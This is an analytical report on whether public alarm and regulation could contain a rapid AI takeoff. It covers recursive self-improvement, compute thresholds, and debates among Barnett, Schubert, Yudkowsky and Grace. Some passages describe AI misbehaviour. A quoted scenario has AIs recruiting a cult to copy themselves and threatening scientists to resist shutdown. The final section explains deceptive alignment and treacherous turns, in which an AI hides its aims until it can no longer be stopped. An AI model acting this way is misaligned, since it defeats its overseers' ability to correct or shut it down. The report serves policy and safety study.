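# Can public alarm and regulation contain a rapid AI takeoff?

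## What a rapid takeoff is and what containing it would mean

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about how long it would last, and some doubt that it will happen at all. A rapid takeoff would last between a few months and about two years, no longer than a single term of the US Congress. It is uncertain whether a frightened public and its governments could restrict the work in time.

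The idea is much older than the AI industry. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) takes this passage as its starting point. Nobody knew how to build such a machine when Good was writing, but the current version of the argument is about ordinary research work inside a handful of companies.

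### Why AI that does AI research could speed things up

Much of that work is painstaking. Researchers adjust settings, run thousands of tests, compare the results and look for ways to get more out of the same chips. Few people do it very well. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, estimates that the top researchers behind the biggest innovations number perhaps in the "double digits". A company cannot hire a thousand more such people, but if it had an AI system that did the work as well as they do, it could run a thousand more copies, as long as it had enough chips. Leading developers currently employ thousands of researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the chips available to one leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions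 of top human researchers, provided that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's systems do.

A bigger workforce alone would give a one-off boost, but AI research also produces better AI, which the company can use in the next round of research, creating a loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways this feedback can happen. A more capable system can take over research tasks that used to need a person. A more efficient system does the same tasks with less computation, so the same chips can run more automated researchers. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that if each new model arrives sooner than the last, the company also has less time to check that it is safe before it starts helping to build its successor.

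This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, often shortened to RSI, but people use the term in two senses. Ord applies it to any case of AI helping to build better AI, even if humans still do almost all the work or the gains quickly fizzle out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human intervention. Recursive self-improvement has been going on for years in Ord's sense but has not started in the newspaper's. In this report, recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, and *full* recursive self-improvement means that they do so without any human involvement. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, writes "We are not there yet" about the full version, which is consistent with the evidence it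 also presents that AI already accelerates AI development.

A software intelligence explosion is the form of the loop in which AI improves the algorithms, data and methods that go into AI, and progress accelerates even though the stock of chips stays fixed. Better hardware could feed a loop too, but Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because it is faster. A company can use an improved system in its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. The difference also matters for regulation, because a chip factory is hard to hide, while a company can start using a better training method on machines it already owns, and outsiders may not learn of it for some time.

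None of this guarantees a runaway. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that push the other way:

- ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones;
- experiments need chips and training needs data, and both may run short;
- some research tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest;
- some steps simply take time, and a training run can last three months or more.

The AI researcher François Chollet is among the critics who expect constraints like these to prevent an explosion, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Very roughly, the outcome depends on whether the automated workforce grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. Progress could also accelerate a good deal without an explosion, and a takeoff could begin while humans still do an important part of the work.

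### From a visible danger to a rule that binds

Containing a takeoff means keeping the growth of AI capabilities within chosen limits, whether by law, by agreement or through the restraint of the companies themselves. This is broader than the established meaning of "containment" in AI safety, which is sealing a system inside a computer or a closed network so that it cannot act on the outside world. Chan and colleagues recommend sealing some research systems in this way. Either kind of containment is possible without the other. For example, a perfectly sealed laboratory might still produce a much stronger model every month.

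For public fear to contain a takeoff, four things have to happen in order.

1. A danger becomes visible.
2. People become alarmed.
3. A rule follows.
4. The rule actually binds.

The danger may become visible through a warning shot, a test result or an expert's testimony. A warning shot is a harmful or frightening event, short of catastrophe, that shows people a danger they had discounted. AI developers use their newest systems internally first, so the people best placed to see a danger work for the company that created it.

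Public alarm is widespread, salient fear among voters, officials or experts that is strong enough to change what they demand. Someone who tells a pollster that AI worries them but votes entirely on the price of food is aware of the issue but not alarmed in this sense. The alarmed don't have to be numerous if they hold the right offices, since a few dozen frightened legislators could matter more than several million frightened voters.

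The next step is a rule, which might be a statute, a treaty or a company's commitment about its own conduct. A rule binds if it changes what developers can do. It may fail to bind if, for example, signatories are free to ignore it, the limit is far above anything that anyone plans to build, or work moves to a country where the rule does not apply. It may also fail if there is no adequate verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping to a limit.

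A poll is evidence about public alarm, and a law is evidence that alarm, or something else, produced a rule. Neither shows whether the rule limits what AI can do. People arguing about AI and regulation often confuse these steps, treating a poll as proof that governments will act or a new law as proof that the technology is under control. They also make this mistake in the pessimistic direction, when they take the weakness of today's rules to show that the public does not care.

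### Capability limits and conduct rules

The kind of rule that results also matters. A conduct rule governs how companies build or sell AI, through duties such as testing, reporting or auditing, but does not limit how capable the AI may become. For example, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) says the European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a very large general-purpose model to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer that meets these requirements may then start on a larger model.

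A capability limit stops or slows the building of more capable AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes one of the bluntest, a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. Such a law would apply no matter how carefully a company tested its superintelligent system or how fully it reported the results.

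Capability limits differ a great deal in severity. A halt stops development above some level, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. Pacing slows progress deliberately without stopping it. Ord mentions speed limits on the increase in capability per month, for instance, and a mandatory waiting period before a new model may help to improve its successors would be pacing as well. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, pictures the difference as a car in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Pacing brings it down from 90 km/h to 50, and a halt stops it. (He wants it stopped, and chose the picture accordingly.)

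The line between the two kinds of rule is sometimes blurry. Suppose a law requires safety tests and lets the government block any model that fails. While models pass, this is a conduct rule. If developers reach a point where nobody knows how to pass, the same law becomes a halt, possibly one that no legislator intended. If a company could comply fully with a rule and still advance as fast as its talent and money allowed, the rule does not by itself contain a takeoff, though it may prevent a lot of harm and may supply information that a later limit would need.

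### Training compute as a yardstick

A capability limit requires a way to measure capability, which is hard, particularly for a model that does not exist yet. Regulators have mostly used training compute instead. This is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), as distinct from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need around 10,000 of these chips running for a year, and somewhat more in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed.

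Training compute appeals to regulators mostly for practical reasons. A developer can easily estimate it before training begins, which is not true of a model's abilities or its number of users. Outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check the figure without learning trade secrets. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so a high threshold spares small firms and universities. Compute is a useful indicator of capability too, because researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it performs. The EU AI Act duties given above as an example of a conduct rule apply to models whose training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. An American executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the threshold for its reporting duties at 10²⁶.

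The American threshold shows that a rule can be in force yet constrain companies little. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports that no known model had crossed 10²⁶ operations by February 2025. The order also covered models that companies were still planning, so it had some effect, but it ended before any known model reached the threshold.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and recommend it as a first filter for choosing which models to test for actual capability. Refinements made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability, so a fixed threshold comes to permit more capable models over time. Heim and Koessler expected this drift to be gradual, which was reasonable in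 2024, but in a software intelligence explosion it would be fast, almost by definition. Capability would climb while the stock of chips stayed the same, and a limit written in FLOP would have to be lowered repeatedly to keep covering the same capabilities.

Partly for that reason, people have begun to look for other measures. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word (*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models cut text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. A naive comparison would therefore be misleading about how close each company is to the same limit.

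### Why the question is live, and where people disagree

By December 2026 all this has become a practical matter. AI is already speeding up AI research. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, mostly because of AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Leading developers are also asking for a slower pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the industry must "slow down enough to navigate it safely". Pachocki, backed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, wants developers to agree on common limits that none of them will cross until they can monitor AI better. President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. Congress is considering several bills, and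 control of Congress is about to change, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Five views of what will happen, or should, dominate the argument.

- Society will react in time: as AI grows more powerful its dangers will become obvious, fear will spread, and governments will tighten the rules before the worst can happen.
- Alarm will come too late, because the dangerous stretch will be short and largely hidden inside companies, while institutions need years to act.
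- Only an international halt would work, since anything weaker leaves somebody still building.
- Development should be slowed, not stopped, so that safety work can keep up without giving away the benefits of AI or handing the lead to a less careful rival.
- Restriction driven by alarm is unnecessary or harmful, because the dangers are smaller or more manageable than frightened people suppose and hasty rules do damage of their own.

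This list mixes forecasts with recommendations, and a person can hold more than one of the views. For example, someone may want governments to agree on a halt now because they expect alarm to come too late. Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk is worth running for new medicines, but much of it is about facts.

Confidence that society will react rests on alarm turning into law fairly reliably. Testing that assumption means looking at how alarm becomes law, what happened to earlier technologies that frightened the public, and, as partial evidence, what alarm about AI has produced so far. Timing also matters, because a political process that reliably produces a good law after four years can't contain a takeoff that lasts one. How long a takeoff would last depends on how sharply AI research can accelerate. Enforcement would be difficult even for a determined government,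 because it would have to find out who is training what, and on which chips. The hardest disagreement may be over other countries. Advocates of a halt or of pacing need rival states, above all the United States and China, to keep to a limit that neither can fully check, and many opponents of restriction assume they would not.

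## The view that society will react in time

The most hopeful of the five views is based on the fact that people dislike being in danger and tend to do something about it. On this view, nobody needs to engineer a public reaction to AI, and governments will restrict it as they have restricted many other technologies.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI and economics, made this case in a 2023 essay. He criticized the way people worried about AI catastrophe often imagine it, with machines becoming steadily more dangerous while everyone outside a small circle of researchers carries on as usual and serious regulation never arrives. Barnett called this the assumption of an inattentive humanity. People did hold this view, and AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, among opinions its author had heard, that it is "practically impossible" to convince AI professors of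 the risk, "let alone any real fraction of humanity".

Barnett traced the assumption to an older picture of how AI would arrive. In 2011 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the technology, described a small team in a basement that has some deep insights and builds a program able to rewrite itself, after which the takeoff is over in weeks or hours. His later essay denying that there would ever be a "fire alarm" for AI fits the same picture. The public could hardly react to a project that small and fast. But companies sell language models openly, and anyone can compare each release with the last.

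Barnett's positive argument has three premises. The first is that people think ahead and often listen to well-informed experts. The second is that capabilities will rise continuously and noticeably over years, so researchers will have time to study each generation of models and demonstrate how it goes wrong. The third is that people naturally care about not being killed by AI and need no special philosophy to do so. He concluded that rules would become stricter and broader as AI systems grew stronger and the public grew more afraid of losing control of them.

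Barnett had a fair amount of evidence. Within about a year there had been President Biden's executive order on AI, a British summit on AI safety, a congressional hearing, an open letter calling for a pause on larger models, a statement by leading AI scientists warning of extinction, and a great deal of press coverage. All this happened while AI was still nearly harmless and had barely affected the economy. He also thought the timing showed that impressive language models had prompted the reaction, rather than any special push by campaigners. A reaction that doesn't depend on campaigners is more likely to happen again. However, only the executive order was a rule, and the other items on his list are signs of alarm or official attention.

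### The pathogen that everyone forgets

One of Barnett's examples of the inattentive assumption comes from *The next decades might be wild* (Hobbhahn, 2022), a speculative history of the years to 2050 by an AI safety researcher who says he has low confidence in the details. In the story's 2030s, hackers steal a drug company's AI model and publish it. Someone uses the model to design a lethal virus, then releases the virus at the airport in Dubai. It kills its hosts too quickly to keep spreading, and the outbreak ends after about 1,000 deaths. A slightly different pathogen could have killed up to two billion people. No major law follows, and after a week the news is covering other topics.

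Stranger incidents come later. A personal assistant messages isolated people who live near its data centre, apparently to found a cult that will break in and copy it. A medical AI threatens the scientists it works with and resists shutdown until people physically destroy the facility. Each time, the public is concerned but forgets as quickly as it forgot oil spills in the 2010s.

Stefan Schubert, a researcher who had already written about how people forecast disasters, found this implausible. He replied that people understand oil spills, so a spill upsets them without making them fear that many more will follow. Harm from a new and poorly understood technology that gets substantially more powerful every year would frighten them in a different way, because it would look like the first of many. Barnett thought the events of 2023 had strengthened Schubert's point. They do seem to have, since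 the public showed more interest in a hypothetical catastrophe than Hobbhahn imagines it showing in a real one.

The forgetful public is only part of Hobbhahn's story, and arguably the weaker part. His public also demands regulation, much as people demanded regulation of banks after the 2008 financial crisis, but it gets only a handful of laws that "basically achieve nothing" except to improve the government's ratings. Legislators struggle to define AI in a way that separates it from other software, and regulators have close ties to the companies. Tax revenue from AI is so large that nobody wants to shut it off by accident, and the companies can move their headquarters to whichever country offers the best terms. Earlier, in the 2020s, AI safety becomes part of the culture war, so a simple bill on auditing models picks up clauses on inequality and autonomous weapons before it can pass. In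 this part of the story, regulation fails even though people are alarmed, so showing that they would be more alarmed does not answer it.

A longer reply posted under Hobbhahn's story argues that the public would worry more than he supposes, that governments are stronger relative to economic incentives than he allows, and that their response would be less misdirected than he expects. These three questions are largely independent, and Hobbhahn is pessimistic about each. A reader might reasonably ask whether he has separate evidence on each point or a general tendency to expect little of people.

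### Sleepwalk bias

Schubert (2016) argues in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that forecasters "too often" assume people will walk into a disaster without trying to avoid it, a tendency he calls sleepwalk bias. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do nothing to avert a bloody revolution. Others overlooked the efforts people would make to prevent environmental collapse, resource depletion, and failures from the Y2K bug, which threatened to crash computers when the year 2000 arrived. Schubert thinks most or all of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

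He suggests two causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than thinking through how millions of people will respond to it. The second is that people mix up predictions and warnings. "This will happen" and "this will happen unless we act" sound alike, and a speaker who wants action has a reason to prefer the first, since listeners may discount the second because they assume somebody will act. If the prediction then frightens people into preventing the disaster, it turns out to be false. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a follow-up to Schubert's post, recommends conditional forecasts instead, which state what would happen given a particular response.

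It is less clear how much this should reassure anyone about AI. Readers objected at the time that the examples were all disasters that failed to happen. A fair test would need a representative sample of warnings, including those about the Second World War, collapsing fisheries and climate change. Schubert accepted part of this. He claimed only that the bias is one reason to be less pessimistic, which other reasons might outweigh, and he wrote that people do sometimes sleepwalk into disaster. They tend to do so when they cannot see the danger in time or cannot act once they have seen it. Either could be true of a rapid takeoff, so predicting that people will sleepwalk into one may not be a bias.

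Optimistic forecasts can be self-defeating too, as Schubert pointed out. If people who might have pressed for rules conclude that rules will come anyway, fewer of them will press. Barnett came close to recommending this when he urged campaigners to put less effort into getting regulation passed and more into getting it right. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* largely supports the idea that ordinary regulation can stop a frightening technology, but it stresses that effective bans do not happen by default, and that people made a concerted effort to bring about the ones that worked.

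### Regulation as a brake on explosive growth

Some economists think AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the usual rate. At present, an economy can use its output to build more machines but can't quickly produce more people. If AI could do people's work, output would buy more AI workers, which would produce more output and new ideas. Regulation is one thing that might prevent this.

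In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30%, provided that sufficiently advanced AI is developed. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) cite his figure but put the odds that widespread automation will arrive this century and then cause explosive growth at about even. Neither estimate isolates the effect of regulation, but Erdil and Besiroglu separately judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth.

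They take the idea seriously. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing hardware, which is easier to find and control than an idea, so regulation seems more feasible to them than it would have a decade earlier. They think large, visible failures might scare people into action. Governments could restrict big training runs, forbid AI to do certain jobs without human supervision, such as those in courtrooms and hospitals, or use copyright law to cut off training data.

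Erdil and Besiroglu argue, however, that governments would be under great pressure to relax any limit on AI, and companies to evade it. AI that could replace human labour might multiply output many times over and bring an overwhelming military advantage. They therefore expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than nuclear power regulation. Arms control has been imperfect and has not stopped proliferation. As a historical example, they cite England's attempt to keep the machines of the Industrial Revolution to itself. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out from the 1780s onwards, and by the 1840s the government had given up.

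Enforcement would also get harder with time. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months as algorithms improve. Over ten years, that would cut the requirement by a factor of about 180 to 10,000, before counting cheaper chips. Many smaller organisations could then afford training runs that once only a giant company could, and governments would have to watch far more people. The human brain runs on very little energy and learns from very little data, which shows that the requirement could still fall a long way.

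This is a serious argument, but it is about whether regulation could hold for several decades. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that regulation might delay AI's economic impact. A delay of two or three years would matter little to a forecast of growth to 2100, but during a takeoff that lasts one year it could achieve most of what people wanted from regulation. At the rates they cite, two years of better algorithms would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about three to six, and a limit on computation set with some margin could still work. But those rates reflect progress made by human researchers and would not hold in a software intelligence explosion.

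Regulation can also slow economic growth without containing a takeoff. A law that kept AI out of hospitals and courtrooms could hold back the economy for years without affecting a company that uses AI to build better AI. Of the measures Erdil and Besiroglu list, the limit on training runs is the most directly relevant to a takeoff.

*Muddling Along* replies to the argument from incentives that politicians have only been told that AI will multiply output, and that promoters of other technologies have made similar promises. It cites American nuclear power, where regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were no longer worth building, even though people had expected nuclear energy to be the power of the future. It also argues that innovation depends on a few clusters of talent and money that don't simply move abroad when regulation crushes them, and that a long pause would slow algorithmic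 progress because talent and money would drift to other industries. This seems right about economic promises, which a government can easily doubt. It is less convincing about military ones, since a government can fear what a rival might do with better AI without believing in a tenfold economy. Talent may also matter less once AI systems do much of the research.

According to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Barnett argued that existing institutions might hold back AI research for 50 years, though not for 1,000, through a regulatory ratchet in which rules accumulate and are seldom repealed.

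### Barnett's forecast and Biden's order

Barnett asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, what policies he still expected governments not to adopt. Habryka named any system of tests that would hold up against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during testing in order to pursue other aims later. Barnett was more optimistic, and gave a probability of 60 to 90% that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models.

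Barnett suggested several ways to test a model for deception. Examiners might put it in a simulated world and watch what it does, or alter its internal settings until it is in effect drunk and then question it. They might use a second model as a lie detector, or inspect the first one's workings for hidden motives. They might also make many slightly different copies in the hope that an honest one would expose the others. Barnett did not claim that any of these tests would be foolproof. If deception proved very hard to catch, he expected the evidence to accumulate and regulators to adjust.

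The forecast has eight years left and could still come true. But that would help containment less than it seems, because a requirement to test for deception is by itself only a conduct rule. The rule could also come too late. If it were adopted in 2034, Barnett would be right even if the takeoff had already happened in 2030.

Barnett's leading piece of evidence, Biden's executive order, lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked it. AI had become more capable in the meantime, so on Barnett's account the rules should have been getting stricter. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, so alarm could quickly become a rule in 2023, but the next president could also cancel it alone. One reversal does not refute a prediction about the long run, but it counts against the idea that regulation only ratchets up. If a change of government can remove the rules, they may not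 be in force when they are needed.

Even in 2023, Barnett worried more about bad rules than about a lack of rules. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which Congress passed with strong support from both parties. To fight piracy, the law banned bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted works, even by people who were not infringing copyright. Some critics believe the ban discouraged cryptography research around the world and left computers less secure, while doing little about piracy. Legislators who don't understand a technology can easily make such mistakes, and Barnett feared that hasty AI laws would reduce the risk slightly but do great harm in other ways.

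Barnett has since moved further in that direction. In April 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2020), a running thread of short posts, he described himself as more optimistic about AI than most people in his circle and less likely to support heavy regulation. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he adds that society tends to regulate technologies too heavily, that he sees no strong reason to expect AI to be an exception, and that campaigning for more rules would probably push regulation further past the best level. He still expects society to react, but he now fears the reaction more. People who agree with him about how governments behave can therefore disagree about whether to encourage them to regulate.

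### If progress stops being gradual

Barnett's argument depends most on his premise that capabilities will rise noticeably over years. So far they have, and METR could estimate even the recent acceleration at Anthropic from outside the company. But the premise might fail once AI systems can improve themselves without people. A commenter on Barnett's essay wrote that regulation can keep up while humans do most of the important research, but may fall behind after that. The technology could then advance too quickly for society to contain, even with widespread public awareness and extensive regulation.

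Barnett was right that a rapid takeoff now looks unlikely to start in a basement, but his reasons do not rule out one inside a large, famous company. The public could watch AI improve for a decade and still miss the decisive months, because the company would be using its newest systems internally before releasing them. Each product release would show outsiders an earlier stage of the work, and the faster the work went, the more outdated their information would be.

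A defender of Barnett's view can answer that governments could use the slow years before those months to pass laws that take effect automatically when AI reaches some level, and to build an agency with the staff and powers to enforce them. This is probably the most plausible way for the view to turn out true, but it would require more of the public than Schubert's reply to Hobbhahn did. That reply depended on people being frightened by a thousand deaths from a technology that was getting stronger every year, whereas here they would have to accept a burdensome limit on systems that had not yet hurt them, and keep it in force through several elections while the benefits of AI grew.

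## The view that alarm will come too late

Legislators would have to pass such laws before most of their voters were frightened, and people who expect alarm to come too late doubt that legislators will do so. Even sensible people can fail to act if the evidence of danger stays ambiguous, or is known only inside a company, until little time is left.

The best-known argument for this view is in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Some people wanted to wait until AGI was clearly near before working on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. Yudkowsky replied that it would never be clearly near. He was writing about when researchers should start work, but a legislature that waits for a clear sign before passing laws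 has the same problem.

### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky starts from an experiment in social psychology. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) had students complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Some students were alone, some sat in groups of three, and others sat with two actors told to show no concern.

| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
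|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |
| One student and two unconcerned actors | 10% of students |

If each group member had been as likely to report the smoke as a lone student was, someone would have reported it in about 98% of the groups. In five of the eight groups nobody did, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. The students who stayed put told Latané and Darley that they had decided it wasn't a fire; they did not say they had been afraid of looking silly. Some took the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two, in different groups, thought it was a truth gas meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

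Yudkowsky attributes the result to pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person acts calm while checking how the others are reacting, and sees only other people acting calm. A fire alarm ends this by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, so nobody loses face by walking out. But an alarm is poor evidence of fire, weaker than smoke coming from under a door. Yudkowsky could not remember a time when he had left a building because of an alarm and there had been a real fire. If people hesitated because they thought a fire improbable, they should hesitate more at an alarm than at smoke. They don't, so Yudkowsky concludes that they are mistaking fear of embarrassment for uncertainty about the fire.

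Psychologists have since found limits to the effect. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis in which it did not hold for violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others can even make people more likely to step in. In CCTV footage of public violence from the Netherlands, South Africa and Britain, somebody intervened in nine out of ten incidents. One plausible reason is that a beating is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas white vapour could be steam. In that case, the experiment is relevant to AI only if the signs of danger from AI are ambiguous, as the vapour was. Yudkowsky spends most of his essay arguing that they will be.

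### Why the signs would stay arguable

Inventors themselves have had little warning of their inventions. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People outside those projects knew even less. Yudkowsky points out that the date of an invention depends on what the best-informed people in the world know, but almost everyone estimates it from what they know themselves.

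He thought AI experts would be no better placed. Those who called AGI distant usually gave three reasons, none of which would change early enough to serve as a warning. They said they did not know how to build it, but researchers will know that only when the last piece is nearly in place. They said their own work was painfully hard, but work at the frontier always feels hard, because companies don't pay experts to do what has become easy. (Yudkowsky reckoned that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field had been able to do with neural networks five years earlier.) They also said their systems were still stupid in many ways, but a machine that no longer seemed stupid in any way would more or less be AGI already.

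Milestones fail as alarms for a different reason. People are unsure how much intelligence a task takes, so the first impressive tasks machines master tend to be ones whose difficulty people had overrated. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers mainly learned that chess was easier to mechanise than they had thought. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, a program that mastered the board game Go, more seriously because its methods looked more general, but he conceded that anyone could argue the opposite. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as feats people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. Machines have now managed all of them, and there is still no general agreement that AGI is near.

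Yudkowsky also doubted that confident forecasts were well founded. At a conference where most of a panel of famous researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One chose Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then 50 to 60%, and the panellist felt sure that nobody would reach 80 or 90%. A few months later, researchers reported a score of up to 70%, which was closer to that range but still below it.

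One reader of the essay compared waiting for AGI to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The player should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the last one. This is a fair model if AGI depends on an unknown number of insights that could arrive at any time. It is a worse model if progress follows measurable trends, such as scaling laws, as it largely has since 2017. A forecaster with a trend line may get the date badly wrong but knows more than the dice player. Unfortunately, recursive self-improvement is one of the things most likely to break these trends, so they may be least useful when people most need them.

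Yudkowsky concluded that nothing short of a running AGI would be a sign that everyone recognised and that let people act without worrying about acting too early. He added that any general panic would start by coincidence, after a Hollywood film, and would be about trivial dangers.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks fire alarms do not work this way even for fires. *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace 2021) describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rang, and the person sitting with actors still stayed in the room. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and moved quickly once a person in a safety vest did.

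Grace suspects that fire alarms, where they help, do so in several ordinary ways. They alert people who are asleep or too far away to notice smoke. They give cautious people a justification for leaving other than their own nerves. In a school or dormitory, they mean that someone in authority will object if anyone stays behind. The noise is also unpleasant enough to be a good reason to go outside, whether or not one believes there is a fire.

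Alarm doesn't have to reach everyone at once. Grace describes how people usually respond to a possible danger. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs and says maybe, a third gets up to look, and concern rises or falls from there. Each person who risks embarrassment makes it easier for the next. Worry about the ozone layer and about recombinant DNA seems to have grown this way, without any single event that convinced everybody. Grace accepts that people in groups are probably biased against caution, but she expects the bias to slow their response rather than prevent it.

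A reader commented on *Beyond fire alarms* that the rarity of alarms might only make matters worse, because most dangers then come without any means of creating common knowledge, and somebody has to work to establish one. The point is fair, but Grace's more important claim is that groups often act without common knowledge. If she is right, the absence of a fire alarm does not show that people will fail to act.

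On Grace's account, alarm could easily come too late. Concern that begins with one nervous person and spreads by conversation takes time to reach a legislature, and embarrassment adds to the delay. The process might be adequate for a danger that grows over twenty years but useless for one that grows over twelve months. Grace says the process doesn't look obviously up to the challenge.

### How a warning could go missing

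Apart from embarrassment, alarm might come late because the most dangerous systems may be hidden from the public. Yudkowsky gave significant weight to the possibility that AGI would resemble the Manhattan Project, with little for outsiders to see until Hiroshima. Companies now have safety as well as commercial reasons to withhold a model. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Anthropic was so worried about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model that in April 2026 it delayed the general release and gave the model only to selected corporations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. The public did hear about Mythos, and a company's refusal to sell its own product can itself cause alarm, but outsiders had to rely heavily on what the company told them.

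Secrecy of this kind matters most in a fast takeoff. If the best internal model is six months ahead of anything the public has seen, the public is only slightly out of date in a takeoff that lasts ten years, but half the takeoff behind in one that lasts a year.

People may also see an incident without taking it as a warning. An AI's attempt to break out of a laboratory is a typical warning shot, but observers can blame it on a careless test, a badly worded instruction or a fault peculiar to one model. Such explanations will sometimes be correct, so they are hard to dispute in any particular case. The developer's patch can then remove the behaviour that frightened people without removing its cause, and it gives officials a reason to consider the matter closed. This could happen even in a slow takeoff, with officials explaining away one incident a year for twenty years.

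Habituation is most likely in a slow takeoff, because people need to live through many incidents to get used to them. Grace remembers fleeing an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that by the last alarm she was fairly unconcerned about fire. Hobbhahn's forgetful public has a similar problem. Schubert replies that people would see such harm as the first of many, which is most convincing when each incident is worse than the one before. If the incidents are about equally bad and hardly anyone gets hurt, people may reasonably conclude that they can live with them. Habituation doesn't have to be permanent, though. Grace describes concern about covid as rising and falling in waves.

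The most troubling possibility is that an AI able to plan would avoid giving a warning. A system that expects its developers to retrain it or shut it down over its aims has a reason to pretend to share theirs until they can no longer stop it. Researchers call this pretence deceptive alignment, and they call the later change in behaviour a treacherous turn. The pretence would distort the evidence, because frightening incidents would mostly come from systems too weak or too clumsy to hide their aims. A few years without such incidents might mean that developers had solved the problem, or that newer systems were better at hiding their aims.

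A treacherous turn doesn't require a fast takeoff, since a system could wait. But the speed of takeoff affects how much evidence comes first. Before developers build a system that hides its aims well, they will probably build some that try to and fail. In a slow takeoff, that stage could last for years and frighten many people, whereas in a rapid one it might be over in weeks. The argument also assumes that AI systems will have stable aims that conflict with their developers' wishes, since otherwise they would have no aims to hide.

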